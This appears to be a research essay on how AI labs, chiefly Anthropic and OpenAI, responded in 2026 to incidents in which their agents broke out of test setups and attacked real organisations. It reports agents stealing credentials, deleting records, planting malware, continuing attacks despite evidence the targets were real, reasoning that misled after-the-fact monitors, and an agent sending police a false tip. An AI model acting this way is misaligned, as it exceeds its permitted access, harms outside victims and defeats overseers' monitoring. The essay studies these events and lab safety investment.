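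Anthropic's risk report offers some evidence on whether managers judge risk against a fixed limit or against their own previous rating. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". If managers accept anything up to "low", this result is still satisfactory and they have no reason to change course. If they compare it with their previous rating, it is a shortfall and they should respond. Anthropic's statements fit the fixed limit, but it had probably already paused some reinforcement learning when it published the report, which fits a comparison with its previous rating.

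The rating itself had also become less reliable, so a lab could fall below its own standard without knowing it. Anthropic had a stronger model, which it called Model 2 and did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

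There is better evidence that Anthropic saw a different cause. On 30 July, it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model that lets it act). It pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had used a connection that someone had left open. The difference is real, but comparing itself with a lab that had done worse also made Anthropic look better. If the setup was the problem, the obvious remedy was to fix it and carry on training.

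Anthropic revised its diagnosis within six weeks. In an assessment published on 9 September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, ignoring evidence that the internet was real. Researchers had replayed Mythos 5's attack from different points and edited what the model saw. It mostly kept attacking when they made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

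If the first diagnosis had been the main reason for not pausing more widely, the new one should have led to a wider pause. Anthropic did not announce one with the assessment. It added tests for this kind of behaviour and had signed an agreement for METR to investigate. It may have thought its new safeguards were enough, because the blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when researchers tested them. But other monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because they classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. In a replica of the test, newer Claude models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

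Anthropic also had no rule that forced it to stop. Axios reports that the company had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened this commitment in February. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, required it to slow down work on Astra. An analyst told Axios in August that Anthropic was essentially in the lead and that not pausing would probably get it to human-level AI first. This competitive position may have influenced Anthropic's decision not to pause, but an outsider's remark is weak evidence of managers' reasoning.

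Anthropic announced a larger delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay affects pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and will last until at least January.

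If Amodei's account is complete, Anthropic raised its aspiration level without a new failure. Raising that level creates a shortfall, just as a bad result would. The break-ins may still have influenced the new standard. The company had also raised $81 billion in its share sale less than two weeks earlier, so it could better afford to wait.

### Comparing the labs

| Lab | First public | Severity | Publicity | Main measures | Resources committed |
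|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Models escaped through an unknown flaw and downloaded private code from Hugging Face | OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had reported an attack | Two-week pause in some training, wider monitoring, largest run on hold | Roughly 20% extra compute on the work it monitors |
| Anthropic | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September | Four incidents, with stolen credentials and data, deleted records and malware on 15 systems | Anthropic came forward before the victims it reached had noticed | Hacking tests stopped, some training paused for several weeks, blocking monitors, rules for testers | Several weeks' delay to some training, with no figure for compute |
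| Meta | 5 August | One company, whose internal systems the model changed | Meta confirmed a press report | An investigation and a promised account of the incident | None known |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies, with no damage according to Google | Google confirmed a press report | Victims told, changes at the testing company | None known |

As the failure prediction implies, the two labs with the most serious incidents took the most extensive known measures, and OpenAI, whose case was the worst, did more than Anthropic. But if the labs were ranked at random by how much they did, the top two would still match the order of severity one time in 12. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed far more than the others, so they may only appear to have done more.

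Publicity explains when companies spoke about the incidents better than when they acted on them. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists had found out. But Anthropic stopped its hacking tests a week before it told the public, and Irregular said in September that it had fixed its known problems weeks earlier, before the story about Google came out.

Meta announced little despite plenty of publicity. In a letter about the incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argued for federal testing standards. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reports that Meta promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". The company was launching its first coding agent the same week, which gave it a commercial reason to say little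 about the incident, but also a reason to reassure customers. An industry analyst told Osmonbekov that security was becoming more important to companies choosing an AI supplier.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. That could explain why both publicised their pauses, but not why Anthropic did so about two weeks after OpenAI.

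Where each company placed the blame may matter just as much. Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's misconfiguration. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, and the only technical changes Google described were to the testing company's procedures. Anthropic could also have blamed Irregular, but it decided to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and later examined its own training. Kim and Rhee found that airlines improved more after accidents whose causes were inside the company. A lab that blames a contractor has less reason to look for a fault in its own models.

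### What the companies left out

Google had known about its three incidents since July. It told The Wall Street Journal, which Willison quotes, that they did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on lucky escapes are a reason to worry about that judgement. This comparison includes the incidents only because the newspaper reported them.

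OpenAI was open about Hugging Face, but it had not disclosed another attack by its agents. In September, outside researchers reported that in May the agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language.

A company can also adopt a safeguard without announcing it. A comparison of the labs on 20 August would have found a training pause at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, which later revealed that it had paused some training after its incidents. Meta and Google may likewise have tightened their monitoring or delayed a model without saying so. Their silence does not show that they did nothing, so the size of their responses remains unknown.

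METR's investigation may settle some of these questions about Anthropic. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, gives METR access to records from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. Finding out whether Anthropic really did more than Meta and Google would require similar access to all three.

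## Do labs cut safety when rivals press them or resources run short?

The labs that had to decide in the summer of 2026 whether to pause were all competing for customers. The pressure prediction is that such rivalry lowers safety investment, and the slack prediction is that spare resources raise it. In older industries, competition did not clearly harm safety, but those firms mostly competed on price under a strict regulator, while AI labs also compete to be first.

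### Two models of competition

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe.

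A firm that moves resources into safety lowers its own chance of winning the race to AGI, while its rivals share the benefit. Each added firm makes this problem worse, and all of them shift resources towards speed. In a hypothetical example, two firms with 100 units of resources between them might put 60 into speed and 40 into safety, while five firms sharing the same 100 might put 80 into speed and 20 into safety. With five firms, AGI would arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

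In one model of the race to AGI, once the number of firms passes a critical level, AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical level, but more dangerous if it is above. If the model is right, slack helps safety only when few firms are racing.

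Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. His model has one AI provider and several businesses that buy access to its model, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice costs the agency money and reputation. Each business can reduce such accidents by paying for extra safety training, and its cost per unit of output is:

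c = a + b/nᵝ

Here n is the amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for having too little data, and β sets how quickly more data helps. Businesses generally buy more safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer business has lower costs and takes customers from the others, which benefits it but not the industry as a whole.

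Under Tsoy's formulas, with three businesses, fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each business buys about 29% more safety data than the industry-wide optimum. But if the number of businesses rises from three to ten in a market of the same size, each buys about 28% less than before, because its profits shrink and it has less to protect. So more competitors don't necessarily mean more safety in Tsoy's model. The provider may make up the difference, since its safety work becomes more valuable as more businesses use its AI model.

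The two models differ in these assumptions:

| | Race model | Market model |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Developers of AGI | Businesses that buy access to one provider's model |
| What they compete for | Arriving first | Customers |
| What safety costs them | Speed | Money |
| Who pays for an accident | Everyone | The business whose chatbot caused it |
| Kind of harm | Catastrophe | Everyday errors, such as toxic replies |

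The provider in Tsoy's model corresponds to a frontier lab, and in the main version it has no rivals. It may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit its safety work brings to buyers. The model therefore offers little reassurance about competition between labs.

Together, the models suggest that a lab under pressure will keep paying to prevent failures that its customers notice, but spend less on preventing harms that it shares with everyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that labs also do too little safety research, because they pay for it upfront and rivals benefit from the results. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, also expects that an AI accident like Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation.

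### How people behave in a race

Experiments let researchers observe how competitors behave instead of assuming it, as they do in models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or Unsafe and advance one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

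Fernández Domingos and Han did not find the effects they had predicted. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analyses, the opponent's behaviour mattered most. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only in an analysis that controlled for first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had not, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The experiment also lacked the race model's shared danger, since each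 player's recklessness put only that player at risk. It provides better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that falling behind makes them reckless.

### Escape clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the plan that later led it to slow down work on Astra. The company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

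This clause is reasonable in that OpenAI's refusal to give dangerous help protects fewer people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But the clause resembles a social aspiration level, because it lets OpenAI lower its safety standards when a competitor's are worse. If two labs had such a clause, each could cite the other's last reduction to justify its own, although the promise to stay stricter than the rival should limit how far standards fall.

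Anthropic's commitment to delay dangerous models now depends on whether it believes it is well ahead of its rivals. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relies on an Axios report, says that Anthropic had previously promised to delay models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new policy, it will hold such a model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

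This is very close to the pressure prediction, since Anthropic would delay a dangerous model if it were well ahead but might release it otherwise. A lead is a kind of slack, because a lab three months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and still release first. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, so outsiders can't easily tell when the exception applies.

The clauses are better evidence of what managers expect to do under pressure than of what they have done, and neither proves that a lab cut anything. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses its clause. In August 2026 it did the reverse and slowed down Astra. The clauses also show how easily a lab can change its own rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in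 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary.

### Less time to test

Testing time is a more direct measure because a lab can shorten it without changing any policy. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People familiar with the process said testing had become less thorough as OpenAI tried to keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

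Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a fair point, since software can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. A new model may also differ so little from the last one that testers can reuse much of their earlier work.

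But testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Automation does little to help testers work out why a model behaved well. In one example of what can go wrong, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o two weeks after the newspaper's report, despite expert testers' doubts.

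This is the strongest evidence from a lab for the pressure prediction, because people who did the testing linked the lost time to competition. However, it comes mostly from unnamed sources at one company. The trend also did not continue unchecked, since OpenAI required alignment tests before its own staff could use Astra in 2026. By then it had faced both a serious break-in and strong competition, and the break-in seems to have influenced that decision more.

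### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to study how to control future AI, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after making the pledge.

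OpenAI clearly did not give the team the compute it had promised, but the promise was vague, so it is hard to judge precisely whether OpenAI broke it. Fortune's sources said that team members never learned whether the compute would come in equal yearly amounts or mostly at the end. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still spend the full amount on similar research.

Part of the reason was that chips were scarce throughout the industry in 2023, and OpenAI needed them to run ChatGPT and train new models. But the shortage doesn't explain why the safety team was the one to go without. How managers divide a scarce resource shows what they consider most urgent, and OpenAI seems to have dealt with its commercial goals first, as Cyert and March would expect.

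Scarcity also becomes a weaker excuse over time, because the pledged amount of compute was fixed and would be easier to spare as OpenAI's total grew. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If its stock of compute grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 stock would be about 7% of the total in 2024, 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026.

### Is money the scarce resource?

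Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures from August. Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion. Anthropic told investors to expect a profitable third quarter by its own measure. OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

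The revenue figures may exaggerate the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Axios reported in October that this method would put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion instead of $50 billion. The accounting difference doesn't explain OpenAI's losses as easily. OpenAI was spending about $2 for every $1 it earned in the quarter of its research pauses. If a shortage of money made labs cut safety, OpenAI should have done less on safety than Anthropic, which was more profitable, but the published record suggests that it did more.

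OpenAI had also suffered the worse break-in, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money. Investors may also keep funding a lab through years of losses, which would make its quarterly loss a poor measure of its slack. Still, money looks like a weak constraint at both companies. An earlier rough estimate put Anthropic's safety research at $400 million of compute in the third quarter. Doubling that would cost about 2.5% of a quarter's revenue at July's rate.

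Chips are harder to find than cash. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's registration statement, which says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity and that the company buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments, well before using it. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. It can therefore hold $131 billion in cash and still have no slack in compute in a given month.

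Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. A rich lab can therefore buy a bigger share, but arranging this takes time. A lab's money is a better guide to how much compute its safety team will have next year than next week, and it can't buy more time before a release. For a safety team that needs an answer before a launch, the scarce resources are compute and time.

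### Who gives up the compute?

Gan's model shows what happens when nothing is idle. A lab divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), and the shares must add up to one:

x + s + i = 1

Gan starts with a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. The lab is in what he calls a takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

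Suppose the lab doubles safety's share of compute to 10%. If the extra compute comes from research, Gan's formulas imply that the lab finishes about 18 days later. The delay is short because the lab's total compute doubles every six months, and because cutting research compute by a given percentage slows progress by a smaller percentage. If the compute comes from customers instead, the lab finishes on time, but customers lose about 6% of the value of its services in the meantime. Either way, the lab learns about safety roughly a fifth faster. Doubling the compute doesn't double the rate of learning because half of the learning, such as what staff discover by watching models in use, needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns.

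Whether a lab loses less by taking compute from research or from customers depends partly on how much research already uses. In the main version of the model, the lab should take it from research if research uses more than about 64% of the total, because a cut then delays progress less. Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers received at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. This suggests that Anthropic should take compute from research, although the 73% also includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models. At OpenAI, research took about half in 2025, so in the model OpenAI should take compute from customers, provided they could later use everything that research frees up. The result also depends on how quickly extra services lose value to customers, which is assumed, not measured.

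Gan also finds that a lab should spend its safety compute early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later risk. In his main scenario, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A constant increase in safety compute that reduces customers' services by 11.5% lowers this chance to 58%, and spending more of the compute early lowers it to 51%. The best schedule he found begins with over a third of all compute going to safety. A lab that waits for failures would tend to spend little at first and more once its models can do serious damage.

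The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and don't predict real risk. The model also covers a single regulated lab whose rivals don't react. In a real race, customers who get worse service may switch to a competitor, and an 18-day delay may let a rival finish first, so taking compute for safety from either source becomes riskier. This is the most plausible way for pressure to reduce safety investment at a well-funded company.

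### Asking everyone to slow down

NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that in September the heads of the two leading labs, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both called for a slowdown, and that OpenAI would delay its initial public offering. Staff had already raised the issue in a July letter on pacing.

The letter matters because labs compete for researchers as well as customers. If skilled people prefer careful labs, a reckless lab will have trouble hiring, and competition will push labs to be safer. But signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and the letter doesn't show how many employees would leave. For *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Axios, 2026), Mills interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety. Kokotajlo has since given talks to current employees and described them as having "conflicted feelings"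 about whether to stop.

The chief executives' calls are harder to interpret. Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, which would bind his rivals too. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as The Decoder reported. A lab that wanted to invest more in safety whatever its rivals did would not need coordination. The race model predicts such calls, because each firm may prefer a slower race but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

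The calls may still be sincere, since a company can want more safety and also want everyone to share the burden. But asking for relief is evidence that managers feel the pressure, so the calls support the pressure prediction more than they contradict it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could reduce the danger of a race between three labs. Without a rule, the labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule chosen to maximise their joint interests would stretch the period to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%. Making every lab use 25% of its compute for safety, without limiting speed, would cut it only to 54%. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race, so the model can't prove that competition makes them do so. It does show why a lab that believes it is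 in such a race would ask for a speed limit as well as a safety requirement.

Gan finds that if one lab slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown, so the industry gets much less protection than it would from a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm will lead others to slow down too. The summer's events offer little support for either view. Anthropic disclosed a training pause two weeks after OpenAI did, but it was responding to its own break-ins.

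Calls to slow down may also be more likely to succeed before AI becomes very dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two evenly matched firms whose AI has become more capable than current safety methods can handle. Both firms can pause while the gap between capability and safety is small, but they race once it grows too large. In the model, each step adds less danger than the one before, which is probably why stopping becomes less attractive.

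On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

OpenAI's delayed listing is also ambiguous. Mills reports that both companies faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify the valuations they hoped for. Public shareholders would add regular profit targets, and in other industries, workers had more injuries at firms that only just met such targets. A company that stays private for longer avoids some of this pressure. But delaying a listing is not in itself a safety investment, because it reduces risk only if managers use the freedom to slow down or test more. A company losing over $10 billion a quarter may also have commercial reasons to wait for better results. Anthropic made the same call for a slowdown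 and still listed in the autumn.

OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November delayed work on important models without any assurance that their rivals would wait. These delays are the best evidence against the idea that labs cut safety under competition, and they show that competition did not push safety investment to zero. But both labs were among the leaders, and a delay of a few weeks would harm them less than it would harm a lab struggling to catch up.

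## How much safety investment comes from foresight or outside pressure instead?

Anthropic's chief executive said that no specific incident had prompted the November 2026 delay, but by then the company's models had broken into several organisations. A clearer case of foresight came 18 months earlier, before any of the break-ins.

### Safeguards for an unconfirmed danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the relevant threshold as "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological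 or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't rule that out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy requires stronger protections unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

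Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 on some test, and the test can be wrong by 15 points either way. A model that scores 25 is below the threshold, because its true level is at most 40. A model that scores 40 could have a true level of 55, so the lab applies the stricter safeguards. A lab that follows this rule will act sooner when its tests are less precise.

For Opus 4, Anthropic added filters, separate AI models that read what users and Claude write and block help with weapons. At first, they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks that work reliably. It introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to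 notice.

The filters use extra computing power, which Anthropic describes only as "moderate compute overhead", and they block some harmless requests. So Anthropic clearly gave something up, but outsiders can't tell how much. The filters also turned out not to cover the company's contractors.

No US law required any of this. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from shortly before the launch, points out that such policies are voluntary. Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to need practice at improving them. Neither reason was a response to an incident.

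### Is a worrying test result a kind of failure?

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do if someone misused it, whereas a failure, such as a break-in, has already happened. Crossing a threshold often looks like success inside the company, because the knowledge of biology that could help a terrorist also helps paying customers, and Opus 4 was doing well by most commercial measures.

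A defender of performance feedback theory has a good argument that the Opus 4 case fits the theory. Anthropic's standard required a model to be demonstrably far below the threshold. Opus 4 fell short of that standard, and managers noticed and adopted a remedy. Cyert and March never required a shortfall to hurt anyone. A firm also starts searching when it misses a sales target, for example. The same argument applies to OpenAI's decision to slow down Astra, which rested on a similar finding.

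Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4. Sonnet 4 had improved less on the weapons tests and kept the older protections. The company's budget, press coverage and legal duties were the same for both models, so they don't explain the difference. Anthropic used the test results to decide which model got the new safeguards, as the defender would expect.

The reply works less well for the earlier decision to prepare them. Anthropic made that decision after launching 3.7 Sonnet, which it had judged sufficiently far below the threshold. This result met the company's own standard, so the theory predicts that managers would carry on as before. Instead, they decided to prepare because they saw some improvement on the biological tests and concluded that a future model would soon come close to the threshold.

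Performance feedback theory can't be tested if researchers choose a company's standard after seeing what the company did, because they could then describe every safety investment as a response to a shortfall. A defender of the theory would run into this problem by arguing that Anthropic's real standard was a comfortable margin and that 3.7 Sonnet had used up part of it.

To keep the theory testable, researchers should count only standards that a company wrote down before it ran the test. They should also count a satisfactory result followed by new safety work as evidence against the theory. Anthropic offered a possible test of the theory when it said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. If it had concluded this and kept developing new protections anyway, foresight would have been the better explanation.

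The theory can be split into a narrow claim, that labs invest after incidents, and a broad claim, that they invest after any result that falls short of a written standard. The ASL-3 case contradicts the narrow claim and partly supports the broad one. But the broad claim leaves much less difference between the theory and foresight, because a lab that responds to its own tests can act before anyone gets hurt, which is most of what people mean by foresight.

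A written threshold, unlike a running average of past results, doesn't drift as models become more dangerous. But managers can weaken what it requires, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Foresight doesn't always lead to investment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff at Musk's companies also foresaw the problems with Grok's images. Anthropic's staff may have been no more far-sighted in 2025, but they had a written rule for what to do about their concern.

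### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central duty requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework for their frontier models (California Legislature, *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models*). Developers must also publish transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if harm is imminent (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

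SB 53 sets no minimum for safety spending. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise companies that don't follow theirs. Most of the leading labs already had a framework, so the law probably led them to invest little more, though it did make their existing promises harder to ignore.

The law should eventually give labs less control over which incidents outsiders can count, because by January 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual reports on the incidents that companies disclose to it. But the reports will be anonymous, so researchers won't be able to match an incident with what the lab involved did next.

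The EU's AI Act has tougher penalties. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

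At Anthropic's July revenue rate, the largest possible fine, 3%, would be about $2 billion. That could exceed what the company spends on safety research compute in a year, which is $1.6 billion based on the rough estimate of $400 million a quarter. The Commission would base an actual fine on the previous year's sales, which were much lower, but the threat is still big enough for managers to take seriously.

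The dates suggest that EU enforcement did not cause OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI shut down much of its research on 20 July, before the EU's new enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. OpenAI had announced its main pauses six days earlier. However, companies had known for two years when the powers would begin, so the measures OpenAI took in August may partly reflect worry about regulators.

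The Act's reach is also unclear. Legal experts dispute whether it applies to the summer's break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on its agents' attack on the software library RubyGems. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident must be to qualify.

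### Did the rules follow incidents?

As in older industries, an incident may lead a company to invest in safety because governments react to it, not because the company seeks a remedy on its own.

SB 53 doesn't fit this account well, because it looks like government foresight. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025 as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. It adopts key parts of a report by an expert working group, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation.

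The federal government also acted before the public knew of any break-in. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that let security agencies examine, before release, the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies could decline and that the order gave the government no power to block a launch.

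The EU had written its rules before the break-ins, but the break-ins affected how officials used them. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission's mention of model recalls in connection with specific incidents is new. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and then sent both companies requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

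Incidents seem to have had a more direct influence in Washington. Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later statements). Basu describes the accord as the government's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord commits the companies to technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

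The accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

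Companies could meet these voluntary pledges with little new work. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, since the auditor has no deadline to finish. Most of the six companies already have people who monitor safety and may only need to give them a new title. The pledge could lead to more new work at xAI, whose safety team was tiny for most of 2025.

Nvidia's participation helps distinguish between the explanations. No break-in involving its models is publicly known, yet it made the same commitments as OpenAI. Its own failures can't explain those commitments, and performance feedback theory predicts that a company with a clean record will relax when its rivals do badly. If Nvidia hires an auditor by the deadline, outside pressure will be by far the best explanation.

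A smaller incident led to something closer to an order. In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither did real damage, because the applications were incomplete and a filter marked the tip as spam. Anthropic appears to have found out only while searching old logs, and it told the affected governments months after the incidents.

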